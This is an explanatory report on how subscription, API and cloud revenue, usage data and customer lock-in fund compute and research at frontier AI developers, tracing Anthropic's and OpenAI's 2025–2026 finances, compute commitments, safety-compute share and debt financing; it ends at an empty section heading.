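# How commercial revenue and usage data feed back into the resources of frontier AI developers

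## How do frontier AI developers earn money, and what does it pay for?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All of them need compute, meaning computing power from specialised chips, in amounts that cost billions of dollars a year. Selling access to the models brings in some of that money. It also gives the developer a record of how people use the models, and over time other companies build products that stop working without them. Customers therefore have some influence on what a developer can build next. How much depends on the sums involved, which have grown very quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Sacra's market-research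 profile of the company, *Anthropic*.

### What customers buy

The simplest product is a subscription. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans, which allow heavier use, cost $100 or $200. Businesses buy subscriptions by the seat, but these can also include metered charges. For example, Anthropic's self-service plan for large companies starts at $20 per seat per month, with staff usage charged on top.

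Metered use mostly runs through the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a developer's model. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they charge less for input than for output. Sacra lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a law firm whose software sends the model 100,000 tokens of contracts and gets back a 5,000-token summary would pay 40 cents for the input and 10 cents for the output.

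Fifty cents is a small amount, but an agent (a model that works through a task on its own) may call the model many times as it reads files, runs commands and checks its results. A customer's spending can therefore multiply without adding users, and it can rise even as prices fall. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

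Developers also sell through cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. A business that already buys computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Claude to the same account, and the cloud company keeps part of the price. OpenAI came to this later because its contract with Microsoft restricted such sales. In February 2026, Amazon became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In April, OpenAI announced an amended agreement with Microsoft that lets it sell all its products through any cloud (OpenAI, 2026).

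Advertising is the newest source of income. OpenAI has begun testing adverts in ChatGPT for people on the free version and on Go, a cheap paid plan. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign that promised to keep Claude free of adverts. Adverts appeal to OpenAI because most of its users pay nothing, yet each of their requests costs money to answer. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of what OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar said in November, gives 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million subscribers, which means roughly eleven in twelve users don't pay.

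### What the money pays for

That cost is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Before that, the developer trains the model by running a great many chips for weeks or months to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Researchers also run experiments to find out what is worth training. The computing used for experiments and new models is usually called research compute, to distinguish it from the computing that serves customers.

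Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of inference grows with every request. Developers therefore have to pay for inference out of each sale first, and can spend only the remainder on research compute, salaries and the next model. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, on compute and infrastructure for both serving customers and research.

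In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on compute than they earned in revenue, a much worse ratio than a year later, and investors covered the gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a set of estimates by a research group that tracks the industry, cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year and Anthropic $6.8 billion. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

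Much of the spending goes to the cloud companies that also resell the models. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to a company filing cited in The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*.

Developers benefit from sales in three ways. The most direct is money, since they can use what is left after inference costs to rent more chips or hire more researchers. Anthropic intends to take this reinvestment further than most businesses could. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop.

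Usage data is what a developer records when people use its models, including conversations, ratings, corrections, and suggestions that programmers accepted or rejected. Some of it can help the developer train the next model, or at least find where the current one fails. Free users can contribute this data even if they bring in no money.

Developers also benefit when customers come to depend on their models. A company that builds its product on one developer's API writes its instructions for that model, tests the product with it and trains staff to use it. Switching to another developer then takes time and money, so the developer can expect part of next year's revenue to come from existing customers.

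OpenAI led in revenue for years but lost that lead in 2026, so the leading developer does not always pull further ahead.

### Where each developer's revenue comes from

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use. Sacra reports that metered use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%.

OpenAI's income is more evenly split, with business customers and consumers now each bringing in about half, according to Friar. Business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters, while consumer revenue grew 20%. Half of a $10 billion quarter, divided among 100 million subscribers, is about $17 per subscriber per month, close to the price of an ordinary subscription. This suggests that subscriptions still make up most of the consumer half, although Friar's split does not separate out advertising.

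The two splits are not directly comparable, because OpenAI groups customers by who they are and Anthropic groups sales by how the customer pays. An office that buys fifty seats of Claude falls in Anthropic's 21%, but the same office buying ChatGPT would fall in OpenAI's business half. The figures support a looser contrast between Anthropic, whose income rises and falls with how much work customers give its models, and OpenAI, which has a large base of people who pay a flat monthly fee.

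Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta can pay for AI out of other businesses, above all advertising. Epoch AI notes that laboratories inside larger technology companies, such as Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, typically receive their compute from the parent company instead of renting it on the market. Google also designs its own AI chips, and it can offer Gemini through Search, Android and Chrome without selling it separately. If Gemini lost its customers, Google could keep funding the research for as long as its management wished, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have to persuade investors if they lost theirs. AI resources therefore depend less on AI sales at Google and Meta. The connection is also harder to measure, since Epoch AI says it cannot cleanly separate the compute these companies devote to frontier AI from the compute behind their core products.

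### The latest revenues

Anthropic's figures are now better documented than OpenAI's. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and a week later it added results up to the end of September in an amendment. Its November listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports, so the public still learns its numbers through investor calls and leaks.

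| Period | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| January–March 2026 | about $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's second- and third-quarter figures, and the first-quarter figure follows from the 18% growth it reports for the second. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew by just under 50% in the third quarter, but their costs differed widely. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, excluding share-based pay and some charitable donations. With those included, it had an operating loss of $567 million.

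### Why revenue figures mislead

The table shows recognised revenue, which is the amount the accounts record as earned in a given period. Headlines more often give run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The two figures differ widely when a company is growing fast. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of $9 billion, about twice its recognised revenue for the year. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion for July to September equals $40 billion a year, but the company told investors that its run-rate at the end of September was roughly $50 billion. The run-rate was higher because OpenAI earned more in September than in July.

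Comparing a company's revenue for a year with a later run-rate can overstate its growth. In a September report on OpenAI, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, listed Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion followed by its July run-rate of about $65 billion. Dividing the second figure by the first gives fourteenfold growth, but the run-rate itself grew about sevenfold, from $9 billion to $65 billion.

A run-rate is also a projection, which holds only if customers keep spending at the same rate. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Most of the $80 billion run-rate that Sacra estimated for October therefore depends on customers who are free to spend less. For private companies, the revenue figure used to calculate the run-rate can also be unreliable. Epoch AI, which compiles run-rates for the main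 developers from company disclosures and press reports, cautions that the press reports may be off in timing or accuracy.

Sales through cloud companies cause a separate problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic have recorded them differently. Suppose a business pays a cloud company $100 to use a model. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense (gross booking). Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of what Microsoft sold, or $20 (net booking). Anthropic therefore appears to have sold five times as much, even though the customer paid the same amount.

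Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice between them depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

The difference in what each developer can spend is much smaller than five to one. Anthropic pays for the computing behind such a sale, whereas Microsoft paid for it in OpenAI's case. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic also gives the cloud company about half of its gross margin, which is what remains after the cost of serving the customer. On a $100 sale that costs $40 to serve, the cloud company and Anthropic would each get $30, compared with OpenAI's $20. If serving costs $60, Anthropic would also keep $20.

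Under the April 2026 agreement, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts and sells. But OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue until 2030, up to a fixed cap, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

These details caused confusion in the autumn. In September several outlets reported that OpenAI's run-rate was close to $70 billion, which Mills corrected to $50 billion in October. OpenAI had given investors the higher figure to show what its revenue would look like under Anthropic's method. By that method the two companies were close. Anthropic's run-rate was $65 billion in July and, by Sacra's estimate, $80 billion at the end of October. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 40%, the difference between its two run-rate figures, gives $14 billion. This is still less than Anthropic's $17 billion, but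 the gap is less than half the reported one.

That is probably the fairest comparison of how much customers spend on each company's models. It is less useful for estimating how much the developers can spend on research, because Mills does not break the extra $20 billion down by partner, and some of it may never reach OpenAI. For Anthropic the distortion was small in 2025, when the cloud companies took about $360 million, or 8% of revenue. The distortion could grow at both companies. Friar said she had learned from Anthropic's success how powerful selling through the cloud companies can be, and that she expects it to contribute strongly to OpenAI's growth in 2027.

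## How much of what a customer pays goes into building the next model?

Anthropic's prospectus gives enough detail to trace a customer's payment most of the way to the research budget, though some gaps must be filled with estimates. OpenAI and Google have published nothing as detailed, so the amount that goes to research can be estimated reasonably closely only for Anthropic.

### Where an average $20 goes

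In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about 55 cents of every dollar customers paid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of that spending went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is at most about 18 cents of each dollar, which leaves at least about 37 cents for research and other uses.

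Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a more exact cost for serving customers, $2.4 billion. That is 27% of the compute bill, or $2.95 of each $20, which leaves $8.04 for everything else the chips did. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing costs for research. This can't be right as it stands, because it is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. It is probably the total for research and development, salaries included. If so, and if all the compute that didn't serve customers fell under research, the six months looked like this:

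| Anthropic's costs, January–June 2026 | Total | Per $20 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that served customers | $2.4 billion | $2.95 |
| Other compute, mostly for research | $6.5 billion | $8.04 |
| Other research costs, mostly staff | $3.2 billion | $3.87 |
| Everything else, including sales, administration and the cloud companies' cut | $4.9 billion | $5.99 |
| All operating costs | $17.0 billion | $20.85 |

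On this reading nearly $12 of each $20 went on research and development, and about two-thirds of that paid for compute.

The costs come to more than $20 because Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million. But part of the cost was pay in shares, which uses no cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that without share-based pay and some other charges, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, or about $2 on each $20. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, or $4.80 on each $20. Anthropic can spend that money on research later, or on anything else.

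The cloud companies' cut is the least certain part of the table. In 2025 it was 8% of revenue, or $1.60 of each $20. It has probably risen since, because Anthropic reportedly gives a cloud company about half of the gross margin on each sale, and the margin has grown as serving has become cheaper. If a $20 sale costs $2.95 to serve, half the margin is about $8.50. Anthropic would then have half as much to spend on research from a customer who buys Claude through a cloud company as from one who buys the same amount directly.

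The $8.04 is also an upper limit on research compute, because chips do other things besides serving customers and running experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for developers to disclose how they use their chips, with separate categories for programs that check requests for misuse and for idle chips. Those two categories take up 11% of the total in the paper's example, which uses invented figures. The proposal also separates out a small share of the computing used to serve customers that contributes to training, because a developer may train the next model on some of the text it produces for customers.

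### How the split has changed

A year earlier, most of what customers paid went to serving them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The first figure comes from a press report of what Anthropic spent on training models. Epoch AI calculated the second from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that 60% of the $4.5 billion in revenue went to inference. That is about $18 on research compute and $12 on serving customers for every $20 of revenue, with investors covering the $10 difference.

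By the first half of 2026, the cost of serving had fallen from $12 to about $3 for every $20 customers paid. One figure comes from projections leaked to the press and the other from a stock-market filing, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the cost fell relative to revenue. According to Kahn, the cost of serving customers grew 135% in a year, while revenue grew 1,300%. Sacra reports that more efficient models, reuse of text the model has already processed, and less idle time for chips can all lower the cost of serving.

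Anthropic reports a broader measure that it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all spending on compute and infrastructure.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.50 |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3 billion | about 0.7 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
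| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

The ratio tripled between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, partly because Anthropic could not get chips as fast as it got customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth but grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO*. Users ran into capacity problems as a result. Some of the improvement therefore came from the chip shortage rather than from efficiency in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic would probably have spent more on compute that spring if it could have.

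Anthropic did spend more in the third quarter, and the ratio fell. It blamed the drop in its margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than capacity under long contracts. The price cuts also contributed slightly. Anthropic estimates that they cost it $600 million, and with that money the ratio would have been 1.78 instead of 1.72.

Revenue growth also slowed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality for a while. He mentions users' dislike of several Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and the data-retention rules attached to Anthropic's Fable model. Some observers also claim customers use less AI in the summer.

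A fall in this ratio isn't necessarily bad for research. As Sacra points out, the ratio includes spending on more than serving customers, so it doesn't measure the profit on a sale. A developer that doubled its experiments would have a lower ratio even if every customer were as profitable as before. In the second quarter, $9.60 of each $20 went to compute, and in the third quarter $11.60 did. The extra $2 may have paid for more research, serving customers more, or only more expensive chips.

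### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through a leak to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, they record costs of $34 billion, or $52 for every $20 of revenue. Close to half of that $34 billion went to Microsoft, including about 81% of the cost of revenue, which is what it costs to deliver the product.

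OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are a poor guide to the split between research and inference. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of compute for both training and running models, and it also took a share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's total cloud bill is more useful for comparison with Anthropic. In 2025 it was $16.3 billion, or $25 for every $20 of revenue, not far below Anthropic's $30. The reported totals don't show how much of OpenAI's $25 went to serving its very large number of free users, which is the figure that would matter most.

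When a company spends $52 for every $20 it earns, any claim about which bills its customers paid is also somewhat arbitrary. One could say that customers covered the cost of serving them and investors covered the research, or that both groups paid part of everything. It is clearer to ask what would change if the company had one more or one fewer customer.

### One more customer

Anthropic spent an average of $8 on research compute for every $20 of revenue across all its customers. Most of that revenue came from large businesses. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of about $230 each.

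Anthropic plans its research months ahead, so one more $20 subscription does not lead it to buy another $8 of research compute. Anthropic receives $20 and has one more person's requests to answer. If those cost the average $2.95, about $17 is left. This is more than the $8 because the new subscriber doesn't add to salaries or office costs. Anthropic could spend the $17 on research, but it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed its prospectus, so in the autumn of 2026 a little more cash was unlikely to change its research plans.

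How much is left also depends heavily on how the customer pays. Metered customers pay for each token, so if they use twice as much, both the revenue and the cost of serving them double. Metered use brings in most of Anthropic's revenue, so for most of its sales the average share left over is a fair guide to how much is left from one more dollar of spending, but it can be badly wrong for subscribers.

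In the first half of 2026, serving requests cost Anthropic an average of 15% of its revenue. A rough way to estimate the cost of serving a subscriber is to assume that each request costs Anthropic 15% of its list price. The estimate is rough because large customers get discounts and subscribers don't pay list prices. A light user on the $20 plan might have thirty short conversations a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the list prices for Opus 5.5, that use would come to 54 cents, so serving it would cost Anthropic about 8 cents and leave nearly all of the $20.

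A heavy user can cost Anthropic more than they pay. Suppose a programmer on the same plan has an agent work through a large body of code once every working day. If each session takes in 2 million tokens and produces 100,000, it would be worth $10 at list prices and cost Anthropic about $1.50 to serve. Twenty-one sessions in a month would cost Anthropic $31, or $11 more than the programmer pays. At the same ratio of serving cost to list price, a $20 subscriber becomes unprofitable at about $136 of monthly use at list prices.

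Anthropic limits such losses by capping how much each plan allows and charging for use beyond the cap. Some subscribers probably still cost more than they bring in, and Anthropic would have more money for research if they left. (For the same reason, the effect of a boycott depends partly on which customers join it.)

Free users pay nothing, but each one may cost very little to serve. If a free user of ChatGPT has the same thirty conversations a month, and OpenAI's costs are like Anthropic's, serving that user costs OpenAI about 8 cents a month. OpenAI has roughly eleven free users for every subscriber, so each subscription would have to cover about 90 cents a month of other people's use. Serving all 1.1 billion free users would cost around $1 billion a year, a small part of what OpenAI earns. The real figure could be several times higher or lower. Developers often give free users a smaller,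 cheaper model, but they may also let them generate images or run long searches, which take far more computing than a short chat.

### When chips are scarce

All of these calculations assume that the developer can buy more compute when it has more customers. In early 2026 Anthropic could not buy it fast enough. Its run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $30 billion in a single quarter, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao. When every chip is busy, a developer can take on another customer only by turning some requests away, slowing the service or moving chips from research.

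When a developer can't immediately get more chips, the rental price of a chip understates what the developer gives up to serve a customer. A $20 sale still uses only about $2.95 of compute, but researchers would otherwise have used those chips that day. The sale therefore slows current research, though the remaining $17 or so helps pay for more research later.

Usually this is still a good trade. Compute would have to become almost six times as expensive before $17 bought less of it than the customer had used. But the delay may matter a lot to a company racing its rivals to release the next model, and a heavy user on a flat fee may leave no $17 to make up for it. Anthropic responded by getting more capacity at short notice. Podcast Digest mentions a deal to use SpaceX's Colossus data centre for consumers and "prosumers" (individuals who use the product for work), and the $5 billion of short-term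 compute in the third quarter fits the same pattern. So Anthropic could get the compute it lacked, but at a higher price.

### What research compute buys

More research compute doesn't speed up progress in proportion, because someone has to think of experiments worth running. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

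software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI as well as by people. With labour fixed, 10% more compute makes progress about 4% faster, and doubling compute makes it 37% faster.

Anthropic's spending has grown by much more than that. The company spent up to $6.5 billion on research compute in six months of 2026, about 3.2 times the 2025 rate. If a dollar bought as much computing in both years, then under the model, progress would have become almost 70% faster with no extra labour.

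Tadepalli uses the model to dispute an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The exponents in the formula are guesses, but he says his main result doesn't depend on them.

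The same model can be used to roughly estimate the effect of higher sales. If Anthropic had sold 10% more in the first half of 2026, at its average serving cost, it would have had about an extra $1.4 billion after serving costs. Spending all of that on research compute would have raised the research compute budget by 21% and made progress about 9% faster. This is close to the most that 10% more revenue could have achieved through compute alone, because the estimate leaves out the cloud companies' cut and assumes that Anthropic saved none of the money and could get the chips at its usual price.

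### How much goes to safety research

Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Out of the average $20, that is less than 50 cents. About 12% of the research compute that week went to AI-driven research.

Anthropic published the estimate in September, days after Amodei had called on the leading developers to slow down together. It proposed that developers measure three things, including compute. Its reason for including compute was that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An outsider can count chips and hours more easily than good ideas. If developers agreed to slow down, they could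 reserve a share of their compute for safety, or limit the share that AI research agents may use.

The 6% is a share of research compute only, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. It also covers only eight days, and a developer's use of chips can change a great deal from month to month because a large training run may occupy many of them for weeks. If one was under way in July, safety's share would look smaller than it is over a whole year. Safety's share of staff could also be well above 6%, because safety researchers who read a model's answers or design tests use far less compute than a team that trains a new model.

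The result also depends on what Anthropic classed as safety work. Much research, such as work on getting a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any project that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. They want outside auditors to check how a company classifies its projects, and they want a random sample of the projects it says do not advance capabilities to be made public.

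For now, Anthropic does the sorting itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and monitor measures like this one. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

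## Do customers or investors pay for the growth in computing power?

In 2026 Anthropic's customers covered its compute bill, and most of the money it had raised from investors remained unspent. Sacra reports that from January to September Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, although compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand.

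OpenAI still needs investors to pay its bills. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's revenue in the first nine months of the year was about $22.4 billion.

Rapid revenue growth also makes investors, lenders and suppliers willing to advance both companies much larger sums than customers have paid so far.

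| Anthropic in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations, January–September | $6.6 billion |
| Raised from private investors in February and May | $95 billion |
| Raised in the November stock-market listing | $81.3 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end of September | $131.9 billion |
| Commitments to buy or lease, mostly compute | $900.9 billion |

The commitments run until 2045, so Anthropic doesn't need $900 billion now, but it needs suppliers to believe it will be able to pay. Without the $95 billion from private investors, it would have had about $37 billion at the end of September, roughly half of what falls due in the following twelve months.

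### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease compute in future years. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion, including that first year, by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The average then drops to about $30 billion a year, though Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts before 2031.

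If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its October run-rate of about $80 billion a year, the company could pay the first year's compute commitments and have $9 billion left for staff and everything else. In later years, the commitments would be $117 billion a year, $37 billion more than its revenue. To pay that while spending 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year.

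The danger here depends on which contracts Anthropic can get out of. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments Anthropic owes the three big cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. The table below adds Anthropic's May agreements with SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI. Willison (2026) quotes the terms of those agreements from SpaceX's prospectus.

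| Supplier | Anthropic owes | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026–June 2033 | Breach by Microsoft, or capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX (May agreements) | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side |

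If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's capacity by July 2033, it would still owe Google the other $21.3 billion. Anthropic could end the SpaceX contract for about $3.75 billion at the full monthly fee, even though that contract looks almost as large as the one with Microsoft.

The three cloud minimums come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of all the commitments. The other 69% isn't necessarily optional, since it includes leases for Anthropic Direct, a plan in which partners secure the land and power for data centres and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Sean also mentions a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations.

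Anthropic's customers have contracted to pay it $13.8 billion in the future, or 5 cents for every dollar it owes the three cloud companies. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering large customers cheaper tokens if they agree to minimum spending over several years.

Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in eleven months after unexpected demand for its coding and office products left it short of capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a developer that buys too much loses its profit margin, and one that buys too little loses customers to its rivals. Buying too little also costs money later. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million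 in the second quarter to a loss in the third because it rented short-term compute, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the growth it thinks possible. Under that rule, a developer that expects more revenue buys more compute years before the revenue arrives. It is hard to know how closely Anthropic has followed the rule, since it signed most of the contracts after he described it.

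### How revenue turns into capital

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The new investors therefore got about 7% of the company. That valuation was about 20 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time, about $47 billion. At the rate its operations brought in cash in 2026, Anthropic would have needed more than seven years to save $65 billion.

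If customers had been spending $1 billion a year more and investors had still paid the same multiple of revenue, Anthropic would have been worth about $20.5 billion more. Selling the same 7% stake would then have raised an extra $1.4 billion at once, while the customers' extra spending would have contributed about $850 million over a year, after the average cost of serving them. Anthropic could also have used the rest of the added value by selling more shares later at the higher price or by paying staff in shares.

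Investors pay this much because they are buying a share of many years of profits, which they estimate partly from current revenue and partly from how fast it is growing. If investors in May had expected slower growth and paid only 15 times revenue, Anthropic would have been worth $705 billion and the same stake would have raised $47.5 billion, even if no customers had left. That is $17.5 billion less than it raised, a difference more than twice what operations brought in over nine months.

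The multiple fell by almost half between August and November. In August, investors were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic, or about 31 times its revenue run-rate of $65 billion. In November, the company proposed a price range that valued it at 16 to 17 times a run-rate of $81 billion, according to calculations in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Its run-rate had risen by a quarter, while its valuation had fallen by about a third. The August valuation was still under discussion, so some of the fall may have been bargaining. The November range was also set during a sell-off in AI shares, according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026).

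The shares sold at $83, above the proposed range. That valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion including share options, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). On the first day of trading, the shares rose as high as $114.99 and were back at about $95 by the afternoon, CBS News reports. The multiple rose from about 18 to about 26 and fell to 21 within hours, although use of Claude cannot have changed much in that time.

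The amount of capital a developer can raise per dollar of revenue varies. A small loss of revenue could cost it many times as much in capital if investors took the loss as a sign of decline, or almost nothing if they thought it was temporary. The effect also depends on when the developer needs to raise money. Anthropic now has enough cash to wait out a few bad months in the stock market, but a developer that must raise money every year to cover its losses has to accept whatever valuation multiple investors offer.

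### Borrowing against future payments

Developers can also get others to borrow for them. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans connected with this plan. Lenders agreed to much of this borrowing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so it is good evidence of how much they will lend against expected growth.

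About $34.5 billion of the loans pay for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Anthropic promised to lease the chips for five years. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, then uses the rent to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. They release the money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, so they never have much more money at risk than the equipment is worth.

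Old chips may not sell for much, however, and Anthropic has a short record as a borrower. Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, therefore promised to cover most of the lenders' losses, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders of $24 billion have this protection and receive 5.75% interest. The lenders of another $4.5 billion don't have it, are repaid last and receive 8.5%. At 8.5%, the $24 billion would have cost $660 million more a year in interest. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that saving, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

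The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Their owners rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Even so, the loans for one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, carry 7.75% interest, and Epoch AI suspects that lenders were worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

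Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be what limits frontier compute in the near term. The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, in its introduction to a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. (Data centres are often measured by the electricity they can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

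Both may be right about different companies. The three on the panel rent out chips as a business and have to borrow heavily to buy them. Anthropic had backing from Google and Broadcom, and a developer without such backers would probably have paid more or borrowed less. Epoch AI also published its study in August, before AI shares fell, and the loans it examined equal only about 6% of what Anthropic has since committed to spend. Those loans show that lenders will finance one or two gigawatts based on expected revenue, but it is still uncertain whether they would finance fifteen.

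### Suppliers who are also investors

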